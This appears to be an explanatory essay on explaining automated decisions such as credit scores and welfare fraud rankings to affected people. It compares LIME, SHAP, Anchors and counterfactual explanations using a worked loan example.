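# Explaining Automated Decisions to the People They Affect: Interaction, Accountability and Control

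## Automated decisions, black boxes and the people they affect

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that a person then approves. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and public authorities use them to choose whose benefits to investigate. Some systems apply rules that an expert wrote. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from records of past cases. Either way, the result is a model, a procedure that turns facts about a person into an output such as a risk score.

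Few adults in rich countries avoid these systems. The German credit bureau SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). People in Germany routinely undergo a credit check when they open a current account or take out a mobile phone contract, and they usually learn only the result. An explanation can help someone get a wrong decision corrected, or it can just make the decision easier to accept, and it is often hard to tell which kind an organisation is offering.

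### The parties

The developer builds the system. The decision-maker is the organisation that uses the system and is accountable for the decision. An employee of the decision-maker operates the system, entering data and reading the output. The affected person, whose loan, job or benefit is at stake, usually never sees the system.

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) divided the people involved more finely into six roles, which also include auditors and the people whose records were used to train the model. In their loan scenario, the lender's senior employees decide how a risk score leads to an offer or a refusal, and another employee tells the customer the result. The one person the applicant can talk to therefore did not build the model or choose the rule, and may know little more about the refusal than the applicant does. *Solving the Black Box Problem*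 (2019) applies the same roles to a bank's risk system and distinguishes the applicant from the people in the training data, who may have no loan application pending and may not know that their records affect other people's applications.

All of these parties were involved in Rotterdam, which from 2017 to 2021 used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the model, and the city took over its development in 2018. Caseworkers supplied many of the inputs, apparently without knowing it. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) found that any comment a caseworker typed into one field of a recipient's file counted as a 1 and an empty field as a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their notes. Recipients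 in the top tenth of the ranking faced a possible investigation, sometimes with a home visit, and few of them realised that an automated system had scored them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*.

These parties want different things from an explanation. A developer wants to improve the model, while a lender wants good decisions. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the lender may also worry that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it. Mistakes also harm some parties more than others. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, observes that a company can profit from selling a risk model without being responsible for individual predictions, while a prisoner may serve extra years because someone mistyped an entry.

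### Decisions by a system and decisions by a person

In some organisations the system's output is the final decision, while in others an employee weighs it along with other information and could decide differently. Legal rights often depend on which of these happens, and organisations are not good at telling which applies to them.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at human involvement in recruitment decisions. *Meaningful human involvement* counts a person as taking part in a decision only if they can really influence it before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Clicking "reject" on whatever the system ranks low doesn't count, and neither does having helped design the scoring months earlier.

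One ICO case study concerns a hiring tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is told to review everyone, but in practice she reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as solely automated, while a successful candidate in the same round got a human decision, even though the same manager clicked the button for both.

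Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed they were using their tools as decision support, but the evidence suggested otherwise. The ICO's wider report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on more than 30 employers who came forward voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. This sample is a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is, but one would not expect volunteers to be the worst offenders. The misjudgement also affected what candidates could find out. The ICO's *Key findings* records that employers often gave them only general information about the tools or referred them to another company's privacy policy.

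A decision is no easier to explain when a human has the final say. Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the affected person then has to find out both how the model arrived at its recommendation and what the human did with it. For example, a manager can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one.

### Secrecy and complexity

A black box is a system whose reasons people cannot see. According to Rudin, this can happen because the model is too complicated for any human to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in machine learning, lists technical illiteracy as another cause, since a reader without training may learn nothing from published code. Someone with the right training can help that reader understand the code but cannot get past a trade secret, and even experts struggle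 with a sufficiently complex model.

COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret but not especially complex. Experts designed it by hand around a survey, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand the model if its owner published it. The secrecy still does harm because people type in the tool's more than 130 inputs and can make mistakes. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, the chance that a given survey contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73 percent. A defendant who cannot see how the score is calculated has trouble showing that an error affected it.

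Model owners defend secrecy by arguing that a published model is hard to sell and that people might game it. Rudin grants that the commercial motive is a real obstacle but largely dismisses the worry about gaming. She argues that if applicants can raise a credit score without becoming better borrowers, the score was badly designed.

Rotterdam, by contrast, disclosed its model, but disclosure did not make the model less complex. Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years on records requests and negotiations with dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam agreed to hand over its model. The journalists could then run it as often as they liked. It had 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Each tree asks up to nine yes-or-no questions in sequence and produces a number, and the model combines the 500 numbers into a score. For one typical man on the list, changing "male" to "female" moved him 4,542 places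 closer to an investigation. That figure does not apply to men in general, because early answers in a tree determine which questions follow. Being male raised some people's scores and lowered others'. Half the people in the data had a 0 for native language, and the city could not say what that code meant.

In 2026, SCHUFA replaced a credit scoring method that used about 250 data points with one built from twelve criteria, each worth a published number of points. According to PwC Legal, a person with no payment disruptions on record gets 264 of the maximum 999 points for that alone. Anyone can add up the total, and SCHUFA stresses that consumers and companies now see the same score.

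Complaints continued all the same. Between March and May 2026, the German consumer advice centres collected accounts from people who could not work out why their rating had dropped when their finances had not changed. Some who asked got only general remarks about the method. vzbv selected striking cases, so they do not show how common such problems are. An open score might still leave applicants unable to understand a bank's decision, because the bank combines the score with other data and applies its own cut-off, and the applicant sees neither. Many companies were also not yet using the open score. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?* reports that about 25 percent of its former industry-score customers had switched, with about half expected to do so by the end of 2026.

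### The loan example

A much smaller model makes it possible to check every claim about explanation by hand. A lender scores applicants as follows, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

score = 40 + income − debt, minus a further 20 if the applicant has a late payment on file and a debt above 10.

The lender approves applications that score 50 or more and refuses the rest. An employee enters the application and passes on the answer. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one late payment on file.

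| Item | Points | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | 40 | 40 |
| Income of 30 | +30 | 70 |
| Debt of 12 | −12 | 58 |
| Late payment on file and debt above 10 | −20 | 38 |

Her score is 38, twelve points short, and the lender refuses the loan.

The formula fits on one line, so this black box is opaque only because it is secret. But it shares, to a small degree, a feature that made the Rotterdam model hard to read. The effect of a late payment depends on the applicant's debt, so we can only say how much it counted for a particular applicant. It lowers this applicant's score by 20 points, but it doesn't lower the score of someone with a debt of 10, who with the same income and the same late payment would score 60 and get the loan.

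The applicant knows that the lender refused her the loan, but not the formula, the cut-off or her score. The late payment on her file belongs to another person with the same name, and she does not yet know it is there. With a correct file, she would have scored 58 and got the loan. The model worked as its developer intended, and inspecting the formula would reveal no fault in it.

Errors of this kind are ordinary. Huang and Grote use a similar case, in which a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because its figures for her debts are outdated or wrong.

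### What she might want an explanation for

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a human-interpretable description of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases were decided differently.

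Explanations take time and money, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues also ask when someone should have to give one. The decision must affect someone other than the person who made it, knowing that it was wrong must be of some use, and there must be some reason to suspect an error. The loan applicant easily meets the first two conditions. The third is harder for her, because the evidence of an error is in a file she has not seen. She may well be surprised by the refusal, and a surprising outcome can count as grounds for suspicion. But many people whom a lender has correctly refused are surprised too, and she cannot tell whether she is one of them.

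The explanation she needs depends on her purpose, and Huang and Grote distinguish three. She may want to judge whether the lender's use of such a model is defensible at all, for example whether it predicts defaults reliably or whether it is fair to penalise late payments only above a certain debt. That question concerns everyone the model scores, and Huang and Grote hold that it should be answered by developers and decision-makers, who have the data and the statistical training. She may instead want to change her own circumstances so that she does better next time, which is usually called recourse. Or she may want this decision reversed because it is wrong, which is a matter of contestability.

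The SCHUFA complaints include all three. One consumer questioned the criteria themselves, asking, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another wanted to know how to improve the score. A third wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address, and learned that he would first have to pay for an official certificate.

The last two purposes put the applicant in different positions towards the lender. If she asks how to do better, she accepts that the refusal was sound, and the lender has good reason to help a future customer. An applicant who wants a reversal suspects a mistake, and the lender may prefer that she not find it. Advice to reduce her debt could well get her a loan next year, but it would leave the other person's late payment in her file.

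Researchers did not develop their explanation tools for such an applicant. In the 1970s MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis, which is useful to a physician. In the 1990s researchers tried to extract readable rules from trained neural networks. When Tomsett and colleagues surveyed the roles in 2018, they could point to methods that helped developers debug a model and operators see which inputs mattered. Work aimed at affected people picked up from about 2017, when legal scholars and computer scientists proposed telling them what would have had to be different for a better result. *Information That Matters* (2024) concludes that explanations still rarely address what affected people need to know. People without AI training asked the researchers about two systems, one for predicting employment and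 one for monitoring health, and many of their questions went beyond the model to the data behind it and where it would be used. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes the same gap in a hospital, where designers who tailor an explanation to the clinician responding to a high-risk alert can easily leave out the patient.

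## Explanations computed after the decision

Most explanation tools do not change the model. They feed altered inputs to a finished system, record the outputs, and produce a short account of one result, called a post hoc explanation. The most common type is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. A lender could use one to tell a refused applicant that her debt was the main reason, without revealing its formula. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) say in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post hoc methods are naturally attractive because they work on models of any complexity and do not require the owner to disclose anything.

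An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output. An unfaithful one can sound just as plausible, so an applicant who sees only the explanation can't tell whether it is faithful.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The procedure has five steps:

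1. Make many altered copies of the person's record.
2. Run the model on each copy and note the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original record.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to these results, so that errors on nearby copies count most.
5. Present the weights in the simple model as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

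Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the model under study, z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is the closeness weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The penalty can be a hard limit on how many inputs the explanation may mention.

LIME is good at exposing some models that get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that the program relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. A developer who sees this knows that the accuracy figure is misleading.

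The result depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. Suppose a lender applies LIME to the loan applicant and, for simplicity, alters only her debt. Copies with debts of 11,000, 12,000 and 13,000 euros score 39, 38 and 37, so the fitted line falls by 1 point per thousand euros. Copies with debts of 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 euros score 62, 38 and 34, so the line falls by 3.5 points per thousand. She could not tell from either slope that the score drops by 20 points at a debt of 10,000 euros. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line may not be faithful where the model bends sharply near the case. They suggest measuring how well the line fits and showing the user that figure too.

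### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. When it is used to explain a model's decision, the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the person's score and a reference score. Several researchers had already applied it to models when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought their methods and LIME into one framework, called SHAP.

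The calculation starts from a comparison record. One at a time, the person's own values replace the values in it, and the change in the score at each step goes to the input that has just changed. Because the order can matter, one does this for every possible order and averages the results. The formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the person's values and the rest have the comparison values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

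The loan applicant (income 30, debt 12, one late payment) scores 38, and a typical approved applicant (income 35, debt 5, no late payment) scores 70. An explanation that compares the first with the second has to account for a gap of −32.

| Order of replacement | Income | Debt | Late payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| income, debt, late payment | −5 | −7 | −20 |
| income, late payment, debt | −5 | −27 | 0 |
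| debt, income, late payment | −5 | −7 | −20 |
| debt, late payment, income | −5 | −7 | −20 |
| late payment, income, debt | −5 | −27 | 0 |
| late payment, debt, income | −5 | −27 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −5 | −17 | −10 |

The 20-point penalty applies only when a late payment and a debt above 10 occur together, so whichever comes later in the order is assigned the whole penalty. Averaged over all orders, each is assigned 10 points.

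Comparing her with a different approved applicant, who has an income of 25, a debt of 12 and no late payment, and scores 53, gives a gap of −15. The two have the same debt, so debt contributes nothing, and the late payment contributes its full penalty in every order. The Shapley values are +5 for income, 0 for debt and −20 for the late payment.

Both explanations are correct. They add up exactly and describe the same refusal by the same formula. But a lender that reports only the main reason would tell the applicant "your debt" in one case and "your late payment" in the other. If she hears about a late payment she never made, she will probably call the lender, but if she hears about her debt, she may just start paying it off. The lender chooses which comparison to use, and she may never learn that it could have used another.

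Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three properties that they say an additive explanation should have. The attributions and the reference score should add up to the actual score. An absent input should get an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its attribution shouldn't fall. The theorem takes the value function v as given, and v already depends on the choice of comparison. It therefore guarantees one set of attributions for each comparison but doesn't help anyone choose between comparisons.

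In practice, SHAP averages over a reference set of many people instead of using a single record. If the set consists of the two approved applicants above, the applicant's values are 0 for income, −8.5 for debt and −15 for the late payment. Income's value is 0 because one of the two earns €5,000 more than she does and the other €5,000 less, even though every thousand euros of income still adds a point. Bordt and colleagues found a similar effect in a small artificial example with two population groups, where changing the reference set from one group to everybody moved almost all the attribution from one input to another.

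Absent inputs can be filled in from the reference set without regard to the person's other values, or only from people who resemble her in the inputs already filled in. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that these two approaches give the same Shapley values only when the inputs are statistically independent, which income and debt rarely are. The number of sets doubles with each input, so nobody could work through the formula set by set for a model like Rotterdam's welfare model, which has 315 inputs. Software instead estimates the values from samples or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

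### Anchors

A LIME explanation doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. If it shows "not" pushing the prediction for "This movie is not bad" towards positive, a reader might conclude that "not" is generally a good sign. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore replaced LIME's weights with if-then rules. An anchor is a rule that the person's record satisfies, and as long as the rule holds, changing the other inputs almost never changes the output.

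The definition of precision makes "almost never" exact:

precision(A) = the expected value, over altered records z that satisfy rule A, of 1 if f(z) = f(x) and 0 otherwise.

To measure a rule's precision, one draws altered records that satisfy the rule and counts the share that get the same output as the person's own record x. Ribeiro and colleagues require at least 95 percent. Because they estimate this share from samples, they accept a rule only when they are sufficiently confident that its true precision reaches the threshold. Among acceptable rules, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, the share of all altered records to which the rule applies. The search starts with an empty rule, tries every possible extra condition, adds the one that gives the highest estimated precision, and repeats until the rule passes. For a model of 400 decision trees that predicted which loans on the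 Lending Club website would go bad, one anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less.

One anchor for the loan applicant's refusal is an income of at most 40, a late payment on file and a debt above 10. Its precision is 100 percent, because anyone who meets these conditions scores below 50. This anchor is useful to her because it mentions the late payment. But precision depends on which records the method samples. Suppose that 96 in every 100 sampled records with an income of at most 40 and a debt above 10 also show a late payment. The lender refuses all 96, so the shorter rule "income at most 40 and debt above 10" has a precision of at least 96 percent. The shorter rule also covers more people, which makes it the better anchor by definition, so the explanation no longer mentions the late payment.

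### Disagreement between methods

Data scientists who use several of these tools on one prediction often get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations conflicted. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

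The interviewees objected when explanations differed in their top inputs, or in the order or direction of those inputs. They accepted different numbers, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. One of them, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. It can also detect disagreement within a single method. The two SHAP explanations of the loan refusal have a feature agreement of 0 for k = 1 and one half for k = 2. They also give income opposite signs.

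Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that disagreement was common across types of model and data. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or said they didn't know. These data scientists had access to the model, whereas an applicant usually gets one explanation and has nothing to compare it with.

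### Models built to fool the explainer

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that the owner of a discriminatory model can make its explanations look harmless. Their method exploits the altered copies of a record that LIME and SHAP rely on. Altering inputs independently makes these copies odd, so a program can learn to recognise them.

The deceptive model has three parts: a biased model, an innocuous one, and a detector that distinguishes real records from artificial ones. A real applicant gets the biased model's decision. When LIME or SHAP probes the system with artificial records, the innocuous model produces the output, so the explanation describes that model rather than the biased one.

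Slack and colleagues tried this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants whom COMPAS had scored, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased models used only race or, for the loans, only gender. The explanations of the disguised models largely hid this. For the German loans, they pointed instead to loan instalments relative to income.

Only a company that intended to deceive would do this, and Bordt and colleagues note that an examiner who could read the code might catch it. The experiment matters most for a regulator who tests a model from outside and relies on the result. A lender that produces its own explanations for applicants has little need for this trick, because it already chooses the method and the comparison.

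### Impossibility theorems

The results so far do not rule out that an honest user with a good method could rely on the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined whether such a user can infer from an attribution how the model would respond to a change in an input, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower the score.

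Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference set. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would have on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

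Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a test with two possible errors. Its sensitivity is the chance of detecting a certain behaviour when the model has it, and its specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the model doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among all the models the user might be facing. The theorem states that for any test using only the attribution,

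specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than a coin toss.

The proof constructs pairs of models that behave differently near the person but get the same attribution, because their behaviour further away offsets the difference. For example, two lenders score people on income alone, and both compare an applicant who earns 30 with someone who earns 25. At the first lender, the score rises steadily from 50 to 55 between those incomes. At the second, it rises from 50 to 60 at an income of 28, then falls to 55 at 30. Income gets an attribution of +5 at both lenders, but a small raise would increase the applicant's score at the first and lower it at the second.

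The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain such pairs, and neural networks of ordinary size qualify. It also requires a reference set that extends beyond the person's immediate neighbourhood. It doesn't cover simple linear models or LIME.

Because the models in the proof may be more contrived than real ones, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them on credit approval. They compared what the attributions implied with how the networks' outputs changed when an input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and no method did well on images.

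A better defence of SHAP is that it is meant to divide up the gap between two scores, which it does correctly, and not to show what would happen if something changed. But people easily read its attributions that way. When the loan applicant is compared with the approved applicant who has the same debt, her debt gets a value of 0. She could reasonably conclude that her debt doesn't matter, but reducing it from 12 to 10 would raise her score from 38 to 60.

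Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it on many altered inputs chosen for the question at hand. For a reasonably smooth model with ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with over 90 percent reliability and no false alarms, whether a 5 percent change in those inputs matters. A lender can do this easily, but an applicant can do it only if the lender allows it.

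### Explainer and recipient with opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing, such as when a developer is looking for a bug or a company is building a diagnostic tool with doctors. Their argument concerns what they call adversarial contexts, such as when a bank refuses someone a loan. The bank expects that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to prefer explanations that give her nothing to challenge.

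A bank can choose the explanation it likes best without lying, because several may be defensible. According to Bordt and colleagues, the bank controls the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact model, and the reference data. They ran four methods on one person's predicted income, using a model with twelve inputs. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest. Bordt and colleagues argue that nobody can show the bank's choice was wrong, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output.

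These demonstrations use individual cases, so they prove that the bank can choose between explanations but not how much choice it usually has. The bank's and the applicant's interests also conflict less when the applicant only wants advice for next time, and Bordt and colleagues note that a long relationship gives the explainer an incentive to be truthful.

A regulator could prescribe one explanation method and one comparison group, just as many countries require lenders to quote the cost of a loan by a standard formula, even though other formulas would be defensible. Such a rule would take away much of the bank's discretion, but the bank would still choose the model, which can affect the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that were about equally accurate and agreed on 94 percent of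 cases. SHAP gave different explanations for the two models' predictions even for a patient on whom they agreed.

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) list four purposes that giving reasons serves in law. They conclude that machine-generated explanations for end users serve only one of them well, which is to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

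### Whether repairs have worked

Researchers have tried to answer these criticisms in the years since. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them. That would spare practitioners some confusion, but methods can agree and all be wrong. *SHLIME* (2025) aims to foil the attack by Slack and colleagues. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search for anchors by reusing earlier rules. Even if the last two methods succeeded completely, an honest lender could still choose its comparison.

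It is hard to say whether newer methods are more faithful, because nobody knows the correct attribution for real data. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, avoided this problem by creating data with 20 inputs, of which only five or six mattered. He trained neural networks on the data and compared four established methods with one of his own. When the right answer depended only on a weighted sum of the inputs, the correlation with the true ranking of inputs was 0.64 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. When inputs acted in combination, the correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.23. On that second task, SHAP assigned about half of its total attribution, and LIME 63 percent, to inputs that had no effect on the right answer. Katakam's method had a higher correlation, 0.53, but still assigned 40 percent to irrelevant inputs.

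These figures may not measure faithfulness. Katakam's standard of truth uses much the same kind of calculation as his method, which may favour that method. More importantly, the standard describes how he generated the data, not what the networks learned. The networks got every training case right but only about 84 percent of new cases on the harder task, so they may well have learned to use irrelevant inputs. If they did, an explanation that reported those inputs would have been faithful.

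In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten explanation methods against the European Union's AI Act. For the article that entitles affected persons to an explanation, they assessed faithfulness, robustness and brevity. SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors at 0.68. LIME scored 0.40 by the same formula, the lowest of the methods they considered suitable for that article.

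These numbers are less precise than they look. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, which Sovrano and colleagues then revised using the literature. They caution that the results do not prove compliance. They tested whether the ranking holds under different weights for the legal requirements, but not under different scores for the methods. They give SHAP full marks for mentioning only inputs that actually contribute, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, in which LIME sometimes did better. None of the properties they score covers the choice of comparison, so both explanations of the loan refusal would get the same high mark.

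Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist is for researchers, but the principle would also apply to a refusal letter. "Compared with a typical approved applicant, your debt counted most against you" is more honest than "your debt was the main reason", and it prompts the applicant to ask what another comparison would show, although the lender still chooses which comparison to use.

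### Models simple enough to read

Rudin's answer is to use inherently interpretable models, which people can read, instead of explaining black boxes. These models include short lists of rules, small decision trees and point systems. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the black box itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. For high-stakes decisions, she would not allow a black box where a readable model performs equally well. Lundberg and Lee agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They developed SHAP for models that are too complex to serve as their own explanations.

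The most common objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Rudin replies that for tables of meaningful inputs, such as credit files or criminal records, the difference is often negligible. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. The linear regression and the random forest also performed almost equally well on the diabetes data. Ribeiro and colleagues argue in *Anchors* that rule-based models are often not accurate enough and hardly work at all for text and images. Their objection is stronger for photographs than for loans. A lender can test it by building a readable model on its own data and measuring how much accuracy is lost.

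A readable model helps the applicant only if she is allowed to see it, and its owner may keep it secret, as with COMPAS. Post hoc methods have an advantage here because they can give her some explanation without the lender agreeing to disclose the model. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they know of no research that has tested such models where the parties' interests conflict.

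Readability also depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that nobody can make sense of a weighted sum with hundreds of inputs, even when every weight is visible, and that a small network of probabilities may make sense only to a specialist. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. Even SCHUFA's published criteria puzzled some consumers.

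The loan formula is about as readable as a model can be. If the lender published it with the cut-off, the applicant could enter her income of 30 and debt of 12, but not the late payment she doesn't know about, and get a passing score. She would then know that the lender's figures about her differ from her own and could ask to see them.

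## Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A lender that wants to keep its formula secret can still tell a refused applicant what would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, call this a counterfactual explanation. In their example, a lender tells a refused applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. They wanted organisations to give such explanations for all automated decisions, including favourable ones, so that people could understand a decision, challenge it, or get a better one next time.

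Three such statements are true of the loan applicant, who scored 38:

| Change | New score |
| --- | --- |
| No late payment on file | 58 |
| Debt of 10 instead of 12 | 60 |
| Income of 42 instead of 30 | 50 |

The lender requires 50 points, so any one of these changes would have got her the loan. If the lender mentions only one, someone has to choose which.

### Finding the nearest change

Wachter and colleagues start from the smallest change that would have produced the desired output. In symbols, the task is to

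minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′,

where x is the person's record, x′ an altered record, f the model, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. In practice, a computer minimises λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) and keeps increasing λ, the weight on missing the target, until the output is close enough. Searches that start from different random records can end in different places, which yields several counterfactuals for one decision.

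The answer depends on how one measures distance. If we count money in thousands of euros, removing the late payment is a change of 1, cutting the debt a change of 2 and raising the income a change of 12, so the late payment is nearest. If we count in tens of thousands, the debt changes by only 0.2 and becomes the nearest. To avoid this, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the median value:

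d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

Dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) works for income and debt. But a late payment is either on file or not, and if fewer than half of all applicants have one, its MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. The lender then has to decide how a late payment compares with a thousand euros of debt, and that decision can determine which explanation the applicant gets.

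Wachter and colleagues showed how the distance measure affects counterfactuals, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to be different for a student to get an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the unweighted distance gave a grade average of 8.4, which is off the scale, and an exam score of 20.6. The weighted distance kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9. For two black students, the nearest change included being white, which is a sign of bias in the network but not something the students could act on.

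A counterfactual also reveals less about the cause of a refusal than it seems to. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing tools produce one type of sufficient reason. Each change in the table would be enough by itself to reverse the refusal, and none is necessary. A lender can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have been approved with an income of 42, but this doesn't show that her income was the problem.

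### What people can change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the desired outcome from a fixed model by altering inputs that they can actually alter. They look for the cheapest action a that works:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x).

The set A(x) contains the actions open to this person. For example, they cannot change their age, and they can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles of the population, so a minimum cost of 0.25 means that the person must move at least one input by at least 25 percentiles to change the decision. For models that add up weighted inputs, their software either finds the lowest-cost action that would change the decision or proves that none exists.

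Researchers audited credit models for recourse by training nine versions of a model on data from 30,000 credit card customers. The versions differed only in how strongly the training penalised the use of many inputs. Accuracy hardly varied, but some versions left some refused customers with no way to get approved, and the median change the others needed to make nearly doubled, from 20 to 39 percentiles. The obstacle was an input that recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted. A developer could restore recourse by recording only recent defaults.

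Another audit used training data that excluded people under 35, because young adults often have too little credit history to appear in such data. To be approved, the median young adult then had to move some input by 66 percentiles, compared with 14 when the training data included everyone. A regulator with access to the model could detect this effect, which a refused young adult could not see from her own letter.

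Someone has to specify in the software what people can change. In that second audit, Ustun and colleagues treated everything except age and number of dependents as changeable. The suggestions for one 28-year-old included having one more payment 60 to 89 days overdue.

A careful lender would do the opposite and mark past late payments as unchangeable. This would remove the first row of the loan applicant's table, which is sensible for anyone who really did pay late. But she could only learn from that row that her file contains another person's late payment. Huang and Grote make a related point about discrimination. The inputs that matter in a challenge, like race or age, tend to be ones people cannot change, so a single counterfactual cannot be expected to help people both challenge a decision and learn what to change.

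### From changed inputs to actions

To raise their income, people have to do something such as change jobs, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and each of these may affect other inputs to the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a lender that scores both income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to earn more, and does so by changing jobs, may be refused again because they have only just started the new job. An applicant who waits for a raise may succeed with a lower income than the lender specified, because their length of employment has grown in the meantime.

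The same thing can happen with the loan formula. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 42 but has to borrow 5 for a car to get there. Her debt is now 17 and her score 45, so the lender refuses her again even though she did what it told her to.

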